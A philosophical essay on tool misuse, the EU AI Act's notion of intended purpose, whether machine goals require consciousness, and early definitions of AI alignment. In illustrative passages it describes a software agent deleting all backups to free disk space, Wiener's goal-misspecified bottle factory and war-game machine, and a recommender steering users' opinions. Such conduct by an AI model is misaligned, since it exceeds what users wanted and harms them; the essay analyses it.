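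Children enforce such rules even for objects that have no purpose. In an experiment reported in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler et al., 2016), an adult took pieces of junk from a rubbish bag and did something arbitrary with them, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a bit of wood. A puppet then moved the shell in a different way, with much the same result. Three-year-olds inferred a rule from the adult's single action and protested when the puppet broke it. Because these objects had no purpose, protest of this kind can't show that a child understands what an object is for.

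Such a protest may not even show that the child has understood a rule. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) list three possible confounds in the experiment by Casler, Terziyan and Greene: the child might be reacting to disobedience towards an adult, trying to help a puppet that seems unable to manage, or noticing that the puppet has not done what it said it would do. They also describe a study by Kenward in which three- to five-year-olds objected more to a puppet that polished jewels with a black marker instead of a cloth than to one that sorted jewels into the wrong colours. A marker cannot polish jewels, so some of what looks like a sense of proper use may be a sense of what works.

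Chimpanzees also form lasting associations between tools and tasks. *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees* (Ebel, Völter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether knowing one use of a tool makes another use harder to find, an effect already shown in people. Eight chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo drank juice through a hose on five separate days, while another eight handled the hose without any juice. All sixteen then had to push a piece of food out of a tube. They also had a stick and a string, but only the hose was both stiff and flexible enough. All eight chimpanzees without drinking experience solved the problem, compared with five of the eight drinkers. That difference was not statistically significant, but the drinkers took significantly longer, and the pattern was similar nine months later. Six of the drinkers sucked on the dry hose during the test, compared with one of the other chimpanzees.

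A further experiment tested whether watching another chimpanzee drink through a straw had the same effect. Only two of the fourteen chimpanzees managed to reach the food with the straw, so the researchers instead measured whether each animal tried to put the straw into the tube at all. Those that had watched the drinking did this less often, which the researchers treat as tentative evidence. The sample was small and came from a single population, and thirteen of the chimpanzees had also taken part in the earlier experiment.

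Being slow to think of a new use is different from regarding it as improper, and none of these chimpanzees had a chance to object to what another did. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* (Gruber, Zuberbühler and colleagues, 2015) reviews field experiments that come closer to the question. Researchers gave wild chimpanzees in two Ugandan communities a leafy stick and some honey trapped in a hole. One community dipped the stick into the honey, while the other stripped off the leaves and made a sponge from them. The same object had a different customary use in each community, much as Scheele says an artefact can have different functions in different groups.

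But Scheele also requires that people enforce the pattern, and Gruber and colleagues found no good evidence that any animal conforms to norms as people do. Such evidence could include animals punishing those who deviate, or following the majority more closely when others are present than when alone. As far as Gruber and colleagues knew, nobody had tested the second in other primates, so the lack of evidence could be due to a lack of experiments rather than a lack of norms.

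None of these studies tests whether a user has to represent a rule, or the tool's purpose, in order to misuse the tool. A chimpanzee that breaks a keeper's radio by cracking nuts with it has a goal of its own and is using the radio for something radios are not for. We can call that misuse, but it would be strange to blame the chimpanzee and more reasonable to blame the keeper who left the radio in the enclosure. A toddler who scrubs the floor with her father's toothbrush is an intermediate case, because she may well know what toothbrushes are for without seeing why it matters.

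### Programs as users, and a world without minds

A program can also use a tool. Suppose a weather service lets each customer make a hundred free requests a day, and a badly written script makes ten thousand overnight. The script doesn't represent the limit, or even the idea of a weather service. The company would probably still call this misuse and write to the script's owner. If use has to be intentional, the owner misused the service through the script, just as the technician with the wrong rack misused chisels through a robot.

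This way of assigning misuse is harder to apply when a program chooses the tool. For example, a person might ask a software agent to free disk space, and the agent might run a backup program to delete all the old backups. The person didn't want that, and the agent's developers never planned for it. One could still hold the person responsible for not supervising the agent, or the developers for not restricting it. But neither of them chose the backup program for this job, and if anything did, it was the agent. Whether the agent counts as a user depends on whether it has goals, and being a user would not make it a suitable target for blame.

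On its widest reading, the question is about a world without minds, and it matters whether that world ever had any. Suppose that people died out and left a factory running where a robot kept driving screws with chisels. On the etiological account, the chisels would keep their function, like the objects that Eaton's Martian finds. Scheele allows in a note that archaeological objects may keep their original function, although his account might seem to imply that the chisels lost theirs along with the community that accepted it. So there is a good case that what happens to the chisels would still be contrary to their purpose, even though nobody would be left to hold responsible or to want a sharp chisel.

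If Baker is right, a world that had never contained minds would have no chisels, but it might have viruses. When a virus infects a cell, the cell's protein-making machinery starts making parts for new viruses. If the machinery has a function in the way that hearts do, that function is to make proteins that help the organism, and the infection diverts the machinery from it. If any diversion from a function counted as misuse, there could be misuse in a world without minds. Biologists do say that the virus "hijacks" the cell, but it seems better to treat the word as a metaphor. The function explains why the machinery exists, but it isn't an instruction that the virus follows or ignores, and nobody is answerable for the result. On Scheele's view that use is intentional action, the virus does not use the cell.

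### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The intended use is the one the provider specifies in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

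This resembles a written use plan. It also avoids Klenk's objection that designers' intentions are hard to discover, because regulators can read the sales brochure. If the sales staff promise that a program can pick out dishonest job applicants, the company will find it hard to claim that it meant the program only to sort application forms.

"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that does not fit the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The definition does not mention bad motives, harm, or what the user knows. It covers a well-meaning doctor's use of a diagnostic program on children when its instructions restrict it to adults, even if the children benefit. It apparently also covers a scheduling program automatically feeding children's scans to the diagnostic program, since it includes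 interaction with other systems. The law thus recognises a kind of misuse in which nobody at the point of use has to represent any purpose, although the provider must have specified one.

The definition leaves out some uses that many people would call misuse. If a company sells software for identifying faces in crowds, and a police force, following the instructions, uses it to pick out peaceful protesters, that use accords with the intended purpose. Other parts of the law may forbid it, but it isn't misuse in the Act's sense. The employer with the biased hiring program doesn't count as misusing it either.

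The Act also departs from the idea that misuse shifts responsibility to the user. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. In Scheele's example, the man who stood on the swivel chair was solely to blame. Under a rule like this one, he could ask whether the manufacturer should have expected people to stand on it.

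### Misuse of a general-purpose model

Standards based on purpose work best for a tool with a specific job. The AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse apply to AI systems, which may contain such a model. If a company advertises its chatbot as a help with any kind of writing, a swindler who has it write a fraudulent email is, in one sense, using it for its intended purpose.

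The same is true of paper. A kidnapper who writes a ransom note commits a crime, but few people would say that he has misused the paper. Wrongful use of things with very broad purposes is mostly a matter of law and morality, and depends little on the object's function. But effectiveness still matters. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents and files invented ones without checking them has relied on a capacity that the chatbot doesn't reliably have. His mistake is more like the Phillips screwdriver case than the murder case, though the consequences for his client may be serious.

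A general model often acquires a narrower purpose when somebody builds it into a product. An airline that sets one up to answer questions about baggage has supplied a use plan, and a passenger who asks it for a poem departs from that plan harmlessly. Under the AI Act, a firm that changes a general chatbot's intended purpose to ranking job applicants, so that it becomes a high-risk system, takes on the duties of a provider. But many people use general models directly, without a product that supplies a narrower plan.

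Developers also publish usage policies, but these mostly list things that users may not do, such as building weapons or defrauding people. A list of prohibitions sets a standard for use without supplying the missing purpose. The AI Act also treats purpose and policy separately, requiring developers of general-purpose models to document both the tasks they intend a model to perform and the acceptable use policies that apply to it.

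So a usage policy can make misuse possible without supplying a purpose, but its prohibitions have different kinds of authority. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the use would still be wrong if the company deleted the rule. Helping someone make a nerve agent would still be wrong, so the rule against it repeats a standard that applies anyway. But using a model's output to train a competing model might be unobjectionable if the company dropped its rule against it, and breaking that rule is misuse only by the company's standard.

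On Scheele's account, if nearly everyone adopts a new use for an artefact, that use becomes proper, whatever the designer wanted. But a company's terms of use do not change because many customers ignore them. A use can also comply with those terms and still break somebody else's rules. A student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot may have done nothing the developer forbids, but her school can reasonably call it misuse.

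Many developers also train their models to refuse requests that the policy prohibits. A model that does this reliably must contain something that distinguishes those requests from others, and a chisel contains nothing like that. But asking the model for help making a nerve agent would be misuse even without that training.

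## Whether having a goal requires consciousness

A software agent that deletes old backups to free disk space looks as if it has a goal. People who think that a machine without consciousness is only a tool have to explain this appearance away, and they can do so as follows:

- A system has a goal only if it represents the outcome it aims at.
- Only a conscious system can represent anything.
- The machine is not conscious.
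- Therefore the machine has no goals.

"Goal" here must mean something the system itself aims at, not just what someone made it for. If the argument that goals require consciousness is sound, any goals an unconscious machine appears to have are someone else's. Each of the argument's premises has serious opponents, and the oldest dispute is about whether goals require representation at all.

### Purpose as feedback

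During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to connect purpose with negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between how things are and a target.

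Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They deny that all machines are purposeful in this sense. A clock's designer made it for a purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A person can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random. By contrast, they think a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose intrinsic to how it performs.

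Such a torpedo steers by its margin of error. If the ship is to the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left, and the correction shrinks as the torpedo comes into line. If the corrections are too strong, the torpedo overshoots and may swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth, a physiologist, and his co-authors compare this with patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

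Some purposeful behaviour is not corrected along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for signals from the frog to alter the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues count the strike as purposeful but reserve "teleological" for behaviour under continuing feedback. They also distinguish simple pursuit from prediction. An amoeba follows a moving source, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be.

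"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that the concept of purpose rests on our awareness of voluntary activity. A person who decides to drink selects the drinking, not the contractions of particular muscles. But this concerns where people get the concept, and the paper's definition refers only to what an observer can detect from outside. A thermostat seems to satisfy that definition, since the difference between the room's temperature and the dial setting controls the heater.

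Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised almost every part of this. He noted, for instance, that a still object would count as "behaving" if other things moved around it, because behaviour was defined as any change in relation to the surroundings. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without bringing in human purposes. The torpedo hits a ship, but it also ends up in pieces on the seabed, and perhaps we call hitting the ship its goal only because the navy wanted that outcome.

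In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year to a critic who, they said, had objected to almost everything in their original paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a driver. Their example also suggests a way to identify a torpedo's goal. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns with it, but nothing in the torpedo corrects its course towards a particular patch of seabed. So an observer can sometimes identify a system's goal by seeing which deviations it corrects, without asking the people who launched it.

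A harder problem is that the thing sought may not exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) discusses a cat that crouches in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse to send it signals or be correlated with it. The natural explanation is that some state inside the cat represents a mouse, which is a good reason to accept that at least some goals require representation.

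Taylor's own account of purposive behaviour, set out in a rejoinder, doesn't yet give a reason to bring in consciousness. It requires a desire, felt or not, and a belief, possibly tacit, that the behaviour will help to satisfy that desire. He used "belief" very broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, although he hadn't thought about the chair. A defender of the argument could answer that the man is still conscious. That moves the question from whether he is conscious of a particular goal to whether only conscious beings can have goals.

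### Predicting a system by its goals

Daniel Dennett proposed a way of ascribing goals to a system without looking for them inside it. We take the intentional stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person playing against a chess computer does this when she works out its best move and expects it to make that move. An alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from physical laws and its physical make-up.

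Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires was just being reliably predictable in this way, but he denied that this made them a matter of taste. In one of his examples, a man phones his wife to say that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. Anyone who overhears the call can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who could calculate the motion of every particle but had no concept of beliefs or desires would find this prediction miraculous, and would have missed something real about the household.

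The intentional stance isn't useful for everything. Newton's laws explain a falling stone's motion better than saying that it wants to reach the ground, which would leave its parabolic path unexplained. Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact for which the stance is worth taking.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that gives an output, or the probability of each output, for what has happened so far. An agent explanation names a goal and supposes that the system usually chooses the best action for reaching it. Let D be the probability that the device explanations, averaged according to how plausible each was beforehand, assign to the recorded outputs. Let A be the same for the agent explanations.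 If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a simple maze with four coloured balloons. The device explanation was that the triangle chose each move according to its last move and whatever was in the cell ahead, while the agent explanation was that it headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The results favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and the agent explanation by about 940 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon.

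The triangle could count as an agent without being efficient. On one run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, and the odds in favour of an agent were still nearly 100,000 to one. The balloon was hard to reach, so a triangle following a simple reactive rule would have been unlikely to reach it. By contrast, the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explained the path of a wall-following triangle better than a goal of avoiding walls did.

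The result depends on which explanations the observer has available. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation was better if agents could have only one goal, but the agent explanation was much better once the calculation allowed agents to change goals.

### A thermostat, a mouse and a go program

Suppose an observer watches a thermostat set to 20 degrees. The device explanation is that it switches the heater on below 20 and off above 20. The agent explanation is that it keeps the room close to 20. Both predict the same switching, so if she initially gives each a probability of one half, she will still do so after watching all winter. Orseau and colleagues make the same point informally when they say the thermostat is on a "knife edge" because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

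Kenton and colleagues would tell her to change something instead of watching for longer. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left.

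Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. A mouse that knows about the change will try to go left. It should also try to go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides in the opposite direction to the one it chose. These changes of policy are evidence that the mouse chooses its direction in order to get cheese. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would do equally well at first, but it would keep turning right after the cheese moved.

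The definition requires the mouse to be "aware" of the change, but the mouse doesn't need to experience anything to meet this requirement. Information about the change only has to reach whatever sets the mouse's policy. Kenton and colleagues explain that the mouse could become aware by learning from repeated trials.

The thermostat alone fails this test, as the example of the heater that cools the room showed, but the thermostat and its designers together pass. The same experiment may not settle the question for Orseau's undecided observer. An agent that knew the heater had been altered would stop switching it on in a cold room, which the thermostat does not do. But an agent that wrongly believed the heater still warmed the room would behave exactly like the thermostat, and the observer can rule out such an agent only if she expects it to notice the falling temperature and learn.

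The two approaches differ more sharply over AlphaGo, the program that beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its policy network can play well by responding to the current position, without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues say that the network strongly invites the intentional stance, because a mechanical description would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. On Kenton's definition, the finished network is probably not an agent, because if the rules were reversed so that the player with less territory won, it would keep making its old moves and lose, whereas the network together with its training would adapt.

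It is odd to deny that a program that beats strong players is trying to win, and odder to say that a thermostat becomes an agent when we include its manufacturer. On Orseau's approach, whether something is an agent depends partly on who is observing it. If an engineer found a short mechanical explanation of the network, the network would become more like a device for her. Yet most people don't think their own goals would weaken if neuroscientists understood their brains better.

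Kenton and colleagues also object that an approach based on actual behaviour can lead us to mistake luck for agency. In their example, a rock happens to fit a pipe and is ideal for stopping water, so "it is trying to block the pipe" may describe it neatly. If a system has only one choice to make, between left and right, a description in terms of goals can't be shorter than a statement of what it did.

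A software agent built on a language model is a more complicated case than the go network. Its numbers may stay fixed while it works, but it can read new information and change its plan. If somebody tells it that the usual command for deleting files now only hides them, it may look for another command that frees disk space. To that extent it passes the test without retraining, because it acts differently when it learns that the effects have changed. People can find out by experiment how reliably a particular model does this.

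The test can also detect goal-directed influence that the designers had hoped to exclude. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content. Earlier researchers had proposed scoring it on clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the real user's opinions. But if engineers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predicted clicks and therefore which recommendations score well. The system may then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, and the test can show this without anyone deciding whether the system is conscious.

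The tests don't detect consciousness either. Someone who is awake but completely paralysed may badly want a drink, yet an observer who can see only her movements has no evidence of any goal.

### Whether representation needs experience

Someone could accept these tests as useful and still say that they pick out things that only seem to have goals. John Searle, the best-known philosopher to hold such a view, distinguished three ways of ascribing intentionality, the property of being about something. "My lawn is thirsty" is a metaphor, and he called what it ascribes "as-if" intentionality. The French sentence "J'ai soif" really is about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Only a thirsty person who says "I am thirsty" has intrinsic intentionality, which doesn't depend on how anybody else uses or describes her.

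Searle would say that the thermostat's dial setting is about temperature only because people made it and can read it. On his view, a note that a software agent keeps, such as "free ten gigabytes", also means something only to people.

Dennett doubted that human beings are as different as this suggests. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen inside a robot that will look after him until then. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and perhaps bargain with other robots, in circumstances its owner cannot foresee. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are really its owner's, then our goals are really those of our genes, which natural selection built us to preserve. If our goals are our own despite this origin, the robot's goals can be its own too.

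Searle could reply that genes don't want anything, so there is nobody we could have borrowed our goals from. This seems right, but we still need a reason to think that a goal a designer did supply must remain the designer's, since parents and armies often give people goals that become their own.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argues that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. He calls this the connection principle. On this view, a sleeping woman can still believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado, because she could bring this to mind when she woke. The principle rules out beliefs and goals in anything that can never be conscious.

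Searle's argument starts from the fact that we think of things in one way rather than another. A man who knows no chemistry may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. Searle claims that facts about neurons or behaviour can never settle which he wants, because any behaviour that gets him one gets him the other. Only the way things seem to him could settle it. But while a desire is unconscious, it consists of nothing but neurons. So an unconscious desire can be for water and not for H₂O only because the neurons can produce a conscious desire for water.

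The weak step is the claim that facts about structure and behaviour can't settle the matter. Suppose an airline's computer has two unconnected records for the same passenger, one under her passport number and one under her frequent-flyer number. If she cancels her booking using her passport number, the computer may still send her an upgrade offer through the other record. The records represent her in different ways, and the difference shows in what the computer does with each. Searle would say that the records represent her only to the airline's staff. But he would then need a further argument, because the difference between them doesn't depend on how anything seems to the computer.

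The psychologists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner studied a patient, D.F., whose brain damage had left her unable to report the orientation of a slot or to match it by turning a card. When they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the correct angle as she reached. Her brain evidently represented the orientation and guided her hand, although she seemed to have no conscious access to that representation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that every representation could become conscious. Searle responded to such cases by denying that these brain states represent anything, which would also mean abandoning many explanations in the science of vision. D.F.'s case doesn't show that a goal can be wholly unconscious, however, because she was conscious of her goal of posting the card.

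Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both explain representation without mentioning experience. For Dretske, a state represents something if it has the function of indicating it. The needle on a fuel gauge has this function because we gave it to the needle. An animal's internal states can acquire such a function through learning. A jay that gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly later avoids monarchs when it sees their markings. A state in the jay's brain now controls this behavior because of what the state indicates. In a thermostat, by contrast, the bending of a metal strip controls the heater because an engineer knew that the bending indicated temperature and wired the strip to the heater.

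Millikan looks at the part of the system that uses the representation. When a honeybee dances in the hive, other bees fly off in a direction that corresponds to the dance. Following the dance helped bees in the past when there was nectar in that direction, which is why they still do it. On her account, the dance both reports where the nectar is and directs other bees to go there. The dance can be wrong, since a bee may arrive and find no flowers. This explanation doesn't depend on whether bees are conscious, which is an open question.

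These theories have problems of their own, especially in specifying exactly what a state represents. But they show that anyone who thinks representation requires consciousness has to argue for it. Dretske thought instead that consciousness depends on representation. He hoped to explain conscious experience as one kind of representation, which would make no sense if every representation already had to be conscious.

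### Whether only living things have goals

Another argument against machines having goals is that only living things have them. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), Hans Jonas accused Wiener and his colleagues of confusing serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose but has nothing at stake itself. An animal's food matters to it because it has to feed to go on existing.

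*The Value Alignment Problem*, an essay on controlling advanced AI, takes a similar position. It holds that a fully autonomous AI would have to be an autopoietic, or self-producing, system with purposes of its own. A cell is autopoietic because it continually makes its own parts, including its membrane. The essay recommends building software tools for particular tasks, which it considers just as effective as an agent that acts on its own behalf, and safer.

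This view gives a reason to doubt that present machines have goals of their own, but the reason doesn't depend on consciousness. A bacterium maintains itself, and few people believe it has experiences. If bacteria have purposes, then having a purpose doesn't require being conscious. It also isn't clear that every goal must serve self-maintenance. A hunger striker pursues a goal that harms her body, and although she has to be alive to pursue it, that doesn't explain what her goal is. A machine that seeks a target with no interest in its own survival might have less at stake than an animal but be just as persistent.

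### Accounts of artificial agency

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin considers which machines are agents by comparing two ways of training a program. In supervised learning, the program learns to give a better output for each input, such as the right label for a picture. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards, and its outputs can affect what happens to it next, so it can learn to make a move that gains nothing now because of what the move makes possible later. Butlin argues that both kinds of program meet conditions for agency that he takes from Dretske, but that only reinforcement learning produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs. He therefore counts only those systems as agents.

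Butlin's account suggests that the program that ranks posts isn't an agent if it only estimates how likely a user is to click on each post, but it may be one if a company trains it to choose posts today that will bring the user back next week. The user might see no difference between the two. In a later article, *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Butlin adds that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment may even act for reasons, in a limited sense.

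Butlin's account is broader than Kenton and colleagues' definition, which usually excludes a program once its training is over. They differ partly because Butlin gives weight to how the system acquired its behaviour, much as Dretske does with the jay, whereas Kenton and colleagues ask what the system would do if circumstances changed from now on.

Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) describes a system by its "agency profile" rather than drawing a single dividing line. The profile records how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it can plan ahead, and whether it can act for reasons. A thermostat works unsupervised but cannot plan, while a chess program plans well but can affect little beyond the board. A software agent with access to a company's computers may score fairly high on several of these dimensions at once,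 and anyone assessing its dangers would want to know which. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), which applies Dung's approach to health care, notes that philosophers still disagree about whether agency requires consciousness.

Writers on engineering and governance mostly set that disagreement aside. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton's definition and notes that it concerns how a system functions, not what it experiences. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) doesn't require an agent to have humanlike mental states, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls AI systems agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals.

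Others think that this stretches the word too far. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reviews a philosophical tradition in which agents act intentionally and their beliefs and desires explain what they do. The paper notes that AI agents are not known to have such mental states, which suggests that they lack genuine agency, but it still argues against developing fully autonomous ones. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) similarly warns software engineers that "agency" means something different in philosophy than in their own field. So one can deny that a program is an agent in the philosophical sense and still expect it to pursue an outcome that nobody wanted.

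### Whether current models are conscious

The argument also assumes that we know the machine isn't conscious. Hardly anyone would dispute this for a thermostat, but the question is open for large language models, partly because there is no accepted theory of consciousness.

In 2023, Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed indicators of consciousness based on the abilities that various scientific theories require of a conscious system. According to one theory, consciousness arises when information in a "global workspace" becomes available to many specialised processes at once. They judged that no AI system of the time was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more sceptical. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being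 alive, not just on performing the right computation.

Asking a model whether it is conscious doesn't help much. It has learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe their experiences, so it could produce convincing descriptions without having any experiences. Its developers can also train it to deny that it is conscious, so a denial is equally uninformative.

Looking inside a model avoids some of this difficulty. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, added one to a model's activity, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. It sometimes did so before the concept had affected its writing, so it wasn't just reading its own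 output.

That is evidence that a model can sometimes report on its own internal states, but not that being in those states feels like anything. A phone also reports on its internal state when it shows its remaining battery charge, and it does so far more reliably. Someone who already accepts a theory on which consciousness consists in monitoring one's own states might take the experiment more seriously, but their conclusion would then rest mostly on the theory.

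Some researchers treat goal-directed behaviour as evidence of consciousness. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that two of the indicators in the 2023 list concern agency, and suggests that agency may be necessary for consciousness. Even if it is, agency may not require consciousness, just as breathing does not require the ability to sing.

If having a goal required consciousness, evidence that a machine had a goal would also be evidence that it was conscious. Someone who watched a software agent repeatedly work around obstacles could use the argument's first two premises to conclude that it had experiences. A defender of the argument can insist that the agent only imitates having a goal. But the defender would then need to know already that the agent isn't conscious, on grounds other than its apparent lack of goals.

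### What consciousness may matter for

Consciousness could matter a great deal for reasons that have little to do with whether a machine pursues goals. If a machine can suffer, people may have duties to it, and switching it off or running it without rest might wrong it. Many philosophers think that a being without experiences can't have the interests that give rise to such duties, however cleverly it acts. Something that could suffer but do nothing about it would have moral status without being an effective agent.

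Consciousness may also matter for moral understanding. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they are not sentient. She suggests that someone who had never felt pain or pleasure couldn't properly understand what it means to hurt another person or why it matters. If she is right, it would be a mistake to blame a software agent for deleting the backups, even if no one had told it to.

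In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), Rufin VanRullen argues that people confuse consciousness with intelligence, and that the threat a system poses depends on its intelligence and objectives. He allows that consciousness could affect the risk indirectly. It might make a machine safer, if empathy helped it to care about people, or it might be necessary for some dangerous ability, in which case engineers who built a machine with that ability would also have made it conscious, whether or not they meant to.

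None of this gives much support to the claim that an unconscious machine can't have goals. To pursue an outcome, a system needs information about its situation and some way of choosing actions by their likely effects. The cat at the empty mousehole suggests that it may also need an internal state that stands for the outcome, but there are reasonable accounts of how a state could do this without experience. Rosenblueth and Wiener's car would have to detect the man and predict which way he would run, but it would not need any experience of what being run over is like.

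## What alignment means, and which systems it applies to

If an unconscious machine can pursue an outcome, it matters which outcome it pursues. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned about this long before anyone spoke of AI alignment. He argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always control it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of practice, which contradicted this belief.

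One of Wiener's examples is a factory programmed to produce as many bottles as possible. It may bankrupt its owner by making a huge stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody could give it enough experience of actual nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the nation does not survive. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in stories that grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

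Wiener thought the danger arose when people described their purpose incompletely and the machine acted so fast or irrevocably that they could not intervene effectively. He wrote that they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning doesn't assume that the machine is conscious. For the danger to arise, the bottle factory doesn't need to wish its owner ill or even represent his finances.

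The factory is hard to explain if misuse is the only danger from a working tool. Its owner meant no harm and used it as intended, to make bottles, and nothing broke. *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) traces the central concern of AI alignment back at least to Wiener's warning. But many later definitions require more of a system than having been given the wrong purpose.

### Trying to do what someone wants

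*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

Suppose an AI buys apples for someone because it thinks they like apples, but they prefer oranges. Christiano calls this behaviour aligned, because the AI was trying to do what the person wanted. His definition covers an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An aligned AI can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident. So an AI that has done harm is not necessarily misaligned in this sense.

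The definition doesn't mention consciousness, but it requires the system to be trying to do something. Christiano admits that this makes the definition "extremely imprecise", since it is unclear how to apply words such as "motive" to an AI. He also notes that alignment becomes hard to talk about when a system can do very little. If the system can't recognise or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned with H.

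In a 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano says that a system is misaligned if it isn't trying to do what we want. He is clearly talking about systems that try to do something, such as his example of an AI that wants paperclips when people want to flourish. Taken literally, the definition would also make every hammer misaligned, because hammers aren't trying to do anything.

A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, quotes a later wording of Christiano's definition that adds "or what we ought to want them to do". An AI that tries to help a terrorist is aligned with him by the 2018 definition, which sets aside the question of what is right, but it is failing badly if it should do what he ought to want.

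### Goals, objectives and objective functions

Other definitions refer to goals or objectives. Thorstad (2026) compares three of them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use "misaligned" in much the same way in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*. They are particularly concerned about goals that a system learns, represents internally and keeps pursuing in situations unlike those in its training. This definition applies only to systems that have goals, whether or not they have acted on them yet.

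Joe Carlsmith starts from behaviour instead. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he defines misaligned behaviour as "unintended behavior that arises specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". So a trading program that loses money is misaligned if it does so by pursuing something other than profit, but not if it is just incompetent. It can be hard to tell which has happened, and Carlsmith admits he has no rigorous test.

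Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems that plan, meaning they use a model of the world to choose actions for the outcomes those actions will cause. He counts AlphaGo as a planner, but not thermostats or forest fires. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count either, unless it chose what to write to promote some objective of its own.

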